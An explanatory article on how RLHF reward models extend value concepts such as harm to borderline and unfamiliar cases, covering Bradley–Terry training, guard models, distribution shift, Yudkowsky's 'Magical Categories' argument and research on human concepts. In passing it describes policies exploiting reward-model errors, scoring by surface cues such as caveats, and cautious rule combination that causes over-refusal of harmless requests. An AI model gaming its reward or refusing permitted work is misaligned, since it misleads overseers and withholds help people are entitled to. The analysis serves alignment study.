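# How reward models generalise value concepts to boundary cases under distribution shift

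## What a reward model learns and what a boundary case is

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on judgements by people or other AI systems about pairs of answers. They then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits goals that nobody can write as a formula. For example, most people can say which of two answers is more helpful, even though few could define helpfulness exactly.

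The judgements show what harm and helpfulness look like in the cases the judges saw. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged, some close to the line between harmful and harmless and some unlike anything in its training data. A common worry is that training produces stable scores for ordinary cases but not for these. Testing this requires care because "boundary case" can mean several things and a reward model's score carries less information than it appears to.

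### From comparisons to a score

InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the standard example of the recipe. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, each consisting of two answers and a label for the better one. To make the reward model, the developers took a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on example answers, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into next-word probabilities, and trained the network on about 33,000 prompts to output a single number instead.

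The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) still presents this design as the default. A small linear layer maps the network's internal state at the last token of the answer to a score. In many systems, however, a language model now does the judging in place of the labellers, as the reward model survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to judgements. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

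$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that the judge preferred in pair $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one that the judge rejected. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out.

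If two answers score 3 and 1, the margin is 2 and the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 0.88. The loss on that pair is 0.13 if the judge prefers the first answer and 2.13 if the judge prefers the second. With scores of 1.2 and 1.0, the margin is 0.2 and the probability is 0.55. Adding 100 to both scores in either pair doesn't change the margin, so the probability and the loss stay the same.

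Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the added constant could differ between prompts without affecting the loss. An answer about gardening and an answer about firearms can both score 3 without being equally good, and no particular score marks where harm begins. The InstructGPT developers had to set the zero themselves, shifting all scores so that their labellers' example answers averaged 0. Score differences predict preferences, but the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). A reward model therefore has a boundary only between answers, where the margin passes through zero. When the question is harm, the two answers of interest are usually one that complies with a request and one that refuses it.

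The formula can also be used to calculate the best-fitting margin from the judges' preferences. If 88 of 100 judges prefer A, the margin is 2, and if 55 of 100 do, it is 0.2. A small margin is therefore the right output when the judges are split, but a poor one when they all agree and the network cannot tell the two responses apart. These two cases cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

All this rests on assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists and describes as often violated: preferences never form a cycle, one number captures everything that matters, preferences depend only on the difference in scores, and it doesn't matter who did the labelling. InstructGPT strained at least two of these. Its labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. They also put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first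 in the final evaluation, so the single score reflected a different ordering of those values from the one used in the test. The labels also record which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces a failure of Bradley–Terry models to this missing information, which leaves the network to rely on whatever surface pattern accompanied winning across similar examples.

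Once trained, the reward model takes the judges' place. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's developers maximised

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

leaving aside a term that preserved general language skills. Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model it started from. The second part grows when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets the price of such drift. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for the judges, and a policy that pursues it hard enough will find places where the two disagree.

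### Generative reward models and guard models

Much of the evidence on how value judgements generalise comes from relatives of the scalar reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers and gives its verdict in words, often after a written critique. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, usually so that an operator can filter them. (There are also implicit reward models. Some developers train the policy directly on preference pairs and read a score off its probabilities afterwards.)

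Generative models can be very close kin. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a language model to answer "A" or "B" when shown two answers, with label smoothing, a technique that moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the target probability to the wrong label. They showed that the loss then becomes

$$-\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B),$$

where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the network's raw outputs for the two labels. That is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge on large margins. Even so, the two types behaved differently in their experiment. When they trained both on the same comparisons, the scalar model did better on 1,000 held-out examples from the same dataset and the generative model did better on 3,000 examples from a different benchmark, a result they call preliminary.

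Other comparisons favour scalar models. Lambert reports that generative models tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 models on prompts that each called for a particular style of answer, and a scalar model did best, with 69.97% of pairs right. The generative models also showed a sharper trade-off between accuracy and giving the same ranking when the prompt was reworded. One language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got between 43.8% and 66.8% of pairs right, depending on the method used to obtain its scores. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect its scores and its preferences cannot be circular. Neither is guaranteed for a generative judge that reads both answers together. A generative judge's failure on a boundary case is therefore a reason to test scalar models on that case, but only weak evidence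 of how they will do.

Guard models are less similar to reward models because they learn an absolute label. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one effect of this. Doubling the share of safe examples in the training data led the classifier to change some borderline test cases from "unsafe" to "safe". Preference data have no such share, since every pair has one winner and one loser. The closest equivalent would be the fraction of pairs in which a refusal beats a compliant answer, but whether that fraction affects a reward model in the same way needs to be tested separately.

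Findings about prompt shortcuts in guard models also apply only partly to reward models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that guard models rely on shortcut features and are overconfident. Its comparisons include harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues, which such models tend to flag. In a reward model, an alarming word in the prompt does damage only if it lowers the compliant answer's score more than the refusal's, because lowering both equally leaves the margin between them unchanged. The guard-model result makes it plausible that a reward model built on a similar language model is sensitive to such words, but the guard models' error rates cannot be applied to it.

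Findings from one guard-model task do not always hold even for another guard-model task. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested off-the-shelf guard models on new labels for whether a whole exchange was harmful. The models did poorly, in part because their developers had defined harm differently and had built several of them to flag prompts alone. Fine-tuning on the new labels improved every model. Evidence from guard models is most direct when developers use a guard model as the feedback signal for training a policy, as the Qwen Team also did, because the guard model then acts as a reward model.

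### Typical cases and three kinds of boundary case

A prototype is a central example or average of a category, to which new cases are compared. The idea comes from experiments on human categories. Applied to a reward model it is a hypothesis: an answer scores highly because its internal representation lies near the average of the answers that judges preferred and far from the average of those they rejected. The arithmetic allows this. If $h$ is the internal state that the final layer reads, and $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the two averages, then

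$$\lVert h-\mu_{-}\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_{+}\rVert^2 = 2(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})\cdot h + \text{constant},$$

which is a linear function of $h$, just like the score. But any linear score can be written in this form with suitably chosen points, so the match in form does not show that a given network has learned the averages of its training data.

A typical case resembles many training examples, and nearly all judges agree on it. For example, a user asks how to build a bomb, and one answer gives instructions while the other is a refusal. Boundary cases differ from typical cases in at least three ways.

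Some boundary cases have a clear answer but misleading wording, and a model that gets them wrong has made a plain mistake. For example, a parent might ask for the quickest way to blow up two hundred balloons before a party. The request is harmless, though it shares a phrase with harmful ones. A harmful request can also be worded gently, as when someone asks how to get an elderly aunt to sign over her house without noticing. Qwen3Guard's developers tried to prevent such mistakes by generating matched pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

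Other cases are contested, meaning that people who know all the facts still disagree about them. For example, a father fears that his fifteen-year-old is in contact with an adult stranger and asks how to read her private messages, and people disagree about whether an assistant should help him. Preference data contain many such disagreements because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes, annotators judge under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may differ. If a test assigns one label to a contested case, a model that gives the other verdict is marked wrong even though no fact about the case makes that verdict wrong.

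The remaining kind of boundary case is new because it separates features that occurred together in the training data. Suppose every training answer that imitated a real person did so to deceive somebody, as in a forged email from an employer or a fake message from a bank. A rule against imitating real people and a rule against deception then give the same verdict on every example. Now a woman asks for a birthday letter in the voice of her late father, to be read by her alone. The two rules give different verdicts on this request, and the labels don't show which to apply because they never recorded which feature the judges minded. People who see the request may agree at once on the right verdict, but if they don't, the case is contested as well.

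Published labels often don't distinguish between these kinds. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be "subject to disagreement across different applications". This definition seems to describe contested cases, but the developers assigned the label by training classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marking the items on which the verdicts conflicted. The label therefore records how sensitive a classifier is to its training mix, and it could apply as easily to an item with a misleading surface as to one that people disagree about.

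### Four sources of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a model was trained on and those it is applied to. For a reward model, the shift can be in the prompts, when users ask about things the training prompts did not cover, or in the responses, when they come from a different language model or are written in a different style. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the two by translating only the prompts of an English summarisation dataset, only the responses, or both.

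A third source is the people or rules behind the labels. The correct verdict can change even when the texts stay the same. Qwen3Guard illustrates this clearly, because an operator can count its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On prompts from OpenAI's moderation test set, the largest model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale to 100, was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another set of prompts, Aegis, strict mode scored higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. Within each test set, the classifier and prompts were the same for both scores, and only the treatment of "controversial" verdicts changed.

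Most studies change several things at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset for helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others for the same value. Such datasets may differ in their prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and labelled preferences. A drop in accuracy between them could therefore mean either that the model misread the answers or that the two groups of labellers wanted different things.

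The fourth source is the policy's own optimisation. This is a shift in the responses, but it has a direction, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. If an error inflates the score of one answer in ten thousand, a test on randomly drawn answers will hardly detect it, but a policy in training may come to produce that kind of answer all the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, most of the comparisons came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on few examples like the optimised answers it later scored. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy and train a new reward model, but further optimisation starts the cycle again.

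### Near the boundary and far from the data

Being a boundary case and being unfamiliar are different properties, and a case can have either one without the other.

Whether a pair of answers is a boundary case is separate from how far it is from the training data. A summarisation dataset may hold thousands of pairs in which both summaries of an article are accurate, but one is a little fuller and the other a little crisper. Judges split on these pairs, so they are boundary cases even though they are common in the training data. If a reward model's preference data are all in English, a child's request in Icelandic for help with homework is far from that data, but any reader of Icelandic would readily prefer an answer that explains the problem to one that insults the child.

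"Boundary" here can mean the concept's boundary, where people's verdicts change, or the model's boundary, where the margin crosses zero. The two coincide only as far as the model has learned the concept. In the Icelandic example the concept is clear, but where the model's boundary lies has to be tested by experiment. Familiar examples can also lie close to the model's boundary and be misjudged there. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a study of image classifiers, found that the images a network misclassified lay much closer to its decision boundary than those it classified correctly.

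An ordinary network's confidence tracks only one of the two properties. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty $u(x)$ is a monotonic function of the distance between the input $x$ and the training data. Standard deep classifiers fail this condition because they compute confidence from the distance to the decision boundary, a point that *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) repeats. Reward models, as people usually read them, fail it too. LeVine and colleagues define the model's confidence in a pair as the larger of the two preference probabilities, which depends only on the size of the margin. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 whether the training data contained ten thousand similar pairs or none.

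## Arguments about extending value concepts to new cases

Years before anyone trained a chatbot with RLHF, people were arguing about how a machine would extend a learned value to new cases. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. RLHF has the same two stages, so the best-known objection to Hibbard's plan also applies to reward models.

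### The argument of "Magical Categories"

The objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, an essay by a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It has three premises:

1. Any finite set of labelled examples fits a vast number of concepts.
2. Which of these concepts a system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others, and this bias may not match what the labellers had in mind.
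3. People's verdicts on new kinds of case draw on values that played no part in labelling the old ones.

It follows that a system can classify every training example correctly and still extend the concept wrongly.

A counting argument supports the first premise. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $N = 2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. If a concept is any way of sorting these images into positive and negative examples, there are $2^N$ concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so $n$ labels leave $2^{N-n}$, and no one could collect enough labels to make a noticeable difference. The same problem arises in far smaller cases. If two features always agree in the training pairs, we cannot tell from the loss which one the score should depend on.

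To illustrate inductive bias, Yudkowsky retells a story that he says may not be true. Researchers train a network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest, and it correctly sorts every photograph they held back from training. It fails in the army's own tests because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead. The held-back photographs could not reveal the mistake because they had the same link between weather and tanks.

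He then supposes that a system learns "smile" from three smiling faces, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative examples. It later encounters a microscopic molecular smiley-face. The examples are consistent with both a concept that includes this object and one that excludes it. If the system's goal is to produce smiles and its concept includes the object, it may fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces.

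A different example illustrates the third premise. Suppose a system learns to tell living people from dead ones using pictures from ancient Greece. It must then judge whether withdrawing life support from Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage, would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whatever matters in her case had no influence on the labels.

The counting premise is true but proves little by itself, because the same arithmetic applies to cats, and networks trained on a tiny fraction of all possible photographs recognise new cats well. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises, which the two examples support in different ways. Hardly anyone would hesitate over the molecular smiley-face, so it illustrates a system whose bias led to the wrong rule. Well-informed people did disagree about Schiavo, and no improvement in the system's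 bias could extract a verdict from the Greek pictures, because their labellers had never had reason to form one.

Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect smile detector would be a poor goal, since a powerful machine could satisfy it by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles. The mistake lies in choosing what to detect, so better generalisation would not correct it. The equivalent for a reward model is an answer that judges really would prefer even though it is bad for them.

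### Hibbard's reply and the evidence from language models

Hibbard (2006) answered an earlier version of the smiley-face example on a mailing list. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. Yudkowsky maintained that the problem was general to supervised learning, and that one can always appeal to some unspecified algorithm that lacks it. Ten days after his first reply, Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem.

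Accuracy alone doesn't make the proposal work, because telling two things apart is different from deciding whether one word covers both. A machine can detect every difference between a face and a molecular smiley-face and still count both as smiles. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically correct this mistake either. A program with a faulty formula for the strength of steel will eventually predict that a standing bridge should have collapsed, and the bridge reveals the error. But no measurement contradicts a program that draws the boundary of "smile" in a place its makers would reject.

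Language models have since made a stronger reply possible. If someone asks a current model whether covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces would be a good way to make people happy, it answers no. Its training text contains many discussions of what happiness is and why people want it, so training on preference pairs doesn't start with all $2^N$ concepts equally likely. Reward models share this advantage because developers usually build them from pre-trained language models. The second premise therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for cases that people have written about. However, people have discussed the smiley-face case online for two decades, so a model's correct answer may come from those discussions. A better test would use a case newer than the training text.

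The usual reply is that knowing a concept is different from having it as a goal. Rob Bensinger made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, takes a similar view in an essay on AI systems that do "human-like philosophy". He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to work out how humans would extend their concepts, but thinks getting them to extend concepts that way is harder.

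A reward model may represent harm well without basing its score on harm, because preference training builds the score from whatever predicted the judges' choices. If the number of caveats in an answer predicted those choices equally well, the score may depend on caveats, even though the original language model could describe the harm correctly when asked. Similarly, a chatbot's correct answer about smiley-faces is weak evidence of what it values. Developers trained it to give answers that people rate highly, and people rate that answer highly whatever else the training rewarded. The answer does show that the network has the concept, which is more than one would expect from labelled examples if Yudkowsky's argument were right.

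A reward model most needs to base its score on the right feature in cases that nobody can check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can be confident about situations they cannot check. A reward model that ranks typical pairs correctly by counting caveats behaves well for the wrong reason.

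### Giving machines human concepts

If the problem is inductive bias, one remedy is to give AI systems biases similar to those of humans. In 2015, Kaj Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain forms concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, and suggested that an AI system with similar mechanisms might learn similar concepts. Developers would then not have to define concepts such as well-being or rights. If the same mechanisms also govern how people extend a concept to new cases, the system would extend it in much the same way.

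Sotala listed several complications. Human concepts may depend on having a body, on leftovers from evolution and on social life, and researchers would need a way to compare a machine's concepts with a person's. His proposal addresses the second premise of "Magical Categories" but only part of the third. People with much the same brains disagreed about Schiavo, so giving a system human mechanisms would not settle whose values it should apply.

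Concepts also affect what a system can learn from people in the first place. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows about the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their actions. The standard method calculates $P(R \mid \zeta)$, the probability of a set of goals $R$ given the observed actions $\zeta$. Rane and colleagues calculate $P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta)$ instead, where $\tilde{T}$ is the person's own simplified picture of how the world responds to actions. If the true picture is $T$, ignoring the difference can reduce the system's performance by at most

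$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards, and the last factor measures how far the two pictures differ in the worst situation $s$ and action $a$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the fraction is 90 times the largest reward, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 9,900 times. A small error about the person's picture can therefore allow a large error about her goals.

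The same researchers tested this on simulated walkers in three simple mazes. Some walkers didn't realise they could pass through light-coloured gaps in the walls. One of these preferred a pink goal, but in two of the mazes the only way to reach it was through a gap, so the walker went to a yellow goal. The standard method inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred pink, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the other three scenarios, at least 98% of participants were right. The joint method's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.970, compared with 0.757 for the standard method, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The researchers also specified in advance which misunderstanding the joint method should test for, and nobody could do that for every judge who compares chatbot answers.

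Preference labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user on the contraceptive pill asks what to take for low mood, and a judge prefers a warm answer that recommends St John's wort. If the judge doesn't know that this herb can make the pill less effective, the reward model learns from a label that records an oversight as a preference.

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, draw a broader conclusion from an example by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker would settle which. Similarly, a chatbot's fluent use of a word doesn't prove that it has the human concept. But Quine's alternatives matter less for reward models than the molecular smiley-face does. If two rules give the same result in every possible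 case, a network's scores will be the same whichever rule it learned. The danger comes from rules that have given the same results so far but give different ones in new cases. Rane and colleagues also point out that RLHF works on behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it encourages human-like concepts.

### What to do when a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, and his colleagues start from cases where a concept that used to work no longer fits the world. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain went with it. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a patient's heart. A police robot using the old definition would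 arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients, even though the patients were about to recover.

Model splintering occurs when features that used to appear together separate. It leads to value splintering when a goal or reward function relied on those features appearing together, because the function can now be extended in several ways that all fit the old labels. For example, a request for a birthday letter in a dead father's voice involves imitation without deception. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, extends the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

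To extend a value concept safely, a system would first have to notice that features that used to occur together had separated. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes how unlabelled data can help. His example uses images of one handwritten digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". The labels don't show whether the top digit, the bottom digit or a single pen stroke matters. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the two digits can vary separately, which makes "top digit" and "bottom digit" the candidates worth considering for what the labels refer to.

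The system would then need to produce several candidate extensions. Armstrong's company built a test for this, using smiling faces with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". When the system is shown a smiling face marked "sad", it should produce both rules, one based on the expression and one based on the word.

The last step is to choose between the candidates. People could do this, or the system could combine the candidates cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores so that a very low score on any of them counts heavily. Suppose the father's letter scores 9 out of 10 under a rule against deception and 1 under a rule against imitation, while a kindly worded refusal scores 4 under both. The letter's total is $\ln 9 + \ln 1 \approx 2.2$ and the refusal's is $2\ln 4 \approx 2.8$, so the refusal wins. Many people would think this result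 is wrong. This kind of caution can itself cause over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a harder case, in which the candidates require opposite outcomes. One candidate might be that his bank balance should always be high, and another that it should be high until some arbitrary date and low afterwards. Armstrong replied that cautious combination is only a placeholder for a full method, and that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. That advice is sensible, but it is an inductive bias that the labels don't supply. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for one class of statistical models. Two models can agree on every observed attribute, but whether they also agree on new ones depends on assumptions about how the new attributes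 relate to the observed ones.

Armstrong accepts that what counts as a good extension is itself a value judgement. Some concepts have one obvious successor, as energy did when physicists adopted relativity, but others have several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat and cold. He thinks no theory guarantees that extending human values will succeed or that it will fail, and that the question is largely experimental.

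### Whether values follow a simple principle

People's behaviour reveals their attitudes to a limited set of outcomes, and a system can match all of these attitudes and still be wrong about the rest. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People value things that seem to have little in common, such as fast cars, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger. Prediction would be fairly easy if people valued things only for the pleasure they bring, but many AI safety researchers conclude from this variety that values are irreducibly complex.

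De Font-Reaulx thinks that they are wrong. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers it from more basic values, such as health. In his formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the person values in $o$ for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. For example, if having flu is worth −10 to someone and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%, then vaccination is worth −1 − (−4) = 3 to her. Nobody needs to have seen her choose a vaccine.

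This shows that a system could predict many values from a smaller set, but not that the smaller set is simple or how to weigh its members against each other. A new poison is an easy case because everyone already objects to poisoning. A father who wants to read his daughter's messages is a harder one. The formula correctly predicts that people care about her safety and her privacy, but whether he should read them depends on how the two are weighed, which the system would also have to learn.

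The argument also weakens the third premise of "Magical Categories". The Greeks cared about recovery, awareness and the wishes of a family, which all matter to decisions about life support, including in Schiavo's case. Pictures labelled "living" and "dead" left these values out, so richer data might have supplied some of what was missing. De Font-Reaulx objects to ordinary utility functions because they record how much someone values an outcome but not why, and preference labels have the same defect.

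### Whether a boundary case has an answer yet

A system can extend a concept wrongly only if there is a right way to extend it. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within the rule's settled core. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the meaning of the word doesn't settle the case and a judge has to decide it with the rule's aims in mind. Friedrich Waismann had argued in 1945 that even a concept with no doubtful cases now can acquire them later, a property he called open texture. For example, people know what a cat is, but no existing rule settles whether the word applies to a creature that grows to an enormous size or comes back to life after dying.

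On this view, a request with alarming words and an innocent purpose belongs to the core, and a reward model that penalises the helpful answer has made a mistake. A contested case belongs to the penumbra, and a case that separates features for the first time may belong to either. Nobody had ruled on molecular smiley-faces before Yudkowsky described them, yet people agree at once that they are not what Hibbard wanted. Schiavo's case produced no such agreement. Something people already shared must explain their agreement about the smiley-faces, so in a sense the answer existed before anyone gave it.

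Carlsmith doubts that every case has an objectively correct answer. His example is whether to use pigs in medical experiments, where different ways of extending our existing moral practices give different verdicts. People may still want an AI system to extend their concepts the way they would, even if they cannot describe that way and it is an accident of human psychology. He adds that less may be at stake near the edge of a concept. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive. But he makes an exception for manipulation, where the line is hard to draw and a mistake by a very capable system could be disastrous.

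If a contested case has no answer until somebody decides it, a reward model cannot get it wrong in the ordinary sense, but it can still decide it in an objectionable way. A judge who decides whether roller skates count as vehicles gives reasons, and others can appeal. A reward model scores one answer higher without anyone having considered the question, and training then pushes the policy towards that answer in every similar conversation.

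### Which premises experiments can test

The counting premise is arithmetic, so it needs no experiment. Researchers can test inductive bias directly by training a reward model on data in which a value and some other feature always agree, then trying it on cases where they differ. The GENIES benchmark does this for several kinds of shift.

Researchers can also test the gap between knowing and rewarding. They can describe a case to a language model and ask for its verdict, then give the same case as a pair of answers to a reward model built from that language model. If the verdict were correct but the reward model scored the worse answer higher, the result would support Bensinger's and Carlsmith's distinction. If both models were correct across many new cases, the distinction would matter less in practice.

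Splintering might also be visible inside a network. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a fragmentation score for the internal direction that represents a change in a concept. The method finds the direction in one setting and tests it in another. The score is the fraction of these tests where the direction does no better than a random baseline. A small sample can inflate the score, because a transfer that goes undetected counts as fragmentation. The measure comes from work on vision models, but researchers could use it to test whether a reward model's direction for harm in medical questions also works for financial ones.

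Testing the premise about missing values requires experiments on people. If researchers can accurately predict a person's verdicts on unfamiliar cases from her verdicts on familiar ones and her reasons for them, then the examples held more information than Yudkowsky supposed. Poor predictions would be harder to interpret, because the prediction method might be at fault. None of these tests can show whether a contested case has a right answer. They can measure how far people agree, but people who agree can all be wrong, and when people disagree, one side may still be right.

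## How people judge borderline cases and what their labels record

Preference labels come from people, so the standard for a reward model's score on a borderline case depends on how people judge that case. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1960s, though mostly with fruit, furniture and coloured dots rather than value concepts such as harm. If people judge a case inconsistently, a reward model that scores it inconsistently is not obviously wrong.

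### Averages and remembered examples

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele made two patterns of nine randomly placed dots, then distorted versions of each. Participants learned to sort the distorted versions into two groups, and later easily sorted the two originals, although they had never seen them. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, traces the idea of a prototype to this experiment. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis extended the idea to everyday categories in 1975, measuring how typical an object is by how many features it shares with other members of its category.

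James Hampton's own version of the theory adds a threshold. An object $x$ belongs to a category if

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x) > t,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is 1 if the object has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the importance of that feature, and $t$ is the threshold. Early prototype theories attributed vagueness to noise in the weights and the threshold, as Hampton, in *Concepts in human adults*, explains. A chair clears the threshold for furniture by so much that the noise makes no difference. Bookends are close enough to it that the verdict can change from one day to the next.

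Exemplar theory, the main rival to prototype theory, holds that people compare a new object with individual members they remember. The two theories mostly agree about typical cases but can disagree about one that lies between groups of examples. Suppose someone remembers ten harmful requests, five about weapons at position 0 on a line and five about fraud at position 10. Their average is 5, so a prototype rule treats a new request at 5 as more typical than one at 1. A simple exemplar rule adds up the new request's similarities to all ten, for instance $\sum_i e^{-|x-x_i|}$. The total is about 0.07 for the request at 5 and 1.84 for the one at 1, so this rule treats the request at 1 as more typical.

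Experiments on real categories have tended to favour exemplar models over prototype models. When people had to classify unfamiliar exotic plants as fruits or vegetables, similarity to individual known fruits and vegetables predicted their choices best. Exemplar models also usually predict typicality ratings better. But Hampton describes a simple neural network, built by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, that produces both exemplar and prototype effects from one learning process, so a trained network need not fit either theory neatly.

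Typicality ratings alone cannot show that a concept is a prototype. Some British citizens are more typical than others, but the law determines who is a citizen. Similarly, a reward model might give its largest margins to typical pairs without comparing them with an average example.

### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

In *Natural categories*, the best-known study of borderline membership, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and asked again in another session. The students agreed with one another that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted their own earlier answers. According to Hampton, people are generally more consistent with themselves than with others,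 so a label on a borderline case partly depends on who gave it.

These judgements have no obvious gap between members and non-members. A textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, gives examples from Hampton's research, in which people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the probability of a "yes" rose with typicality along a threshold curve. There were systematic exceptions, such as whales, which people rated as quite typical of fish but seldom classified as fish, because something they knew about whales outweighed the resemblance.

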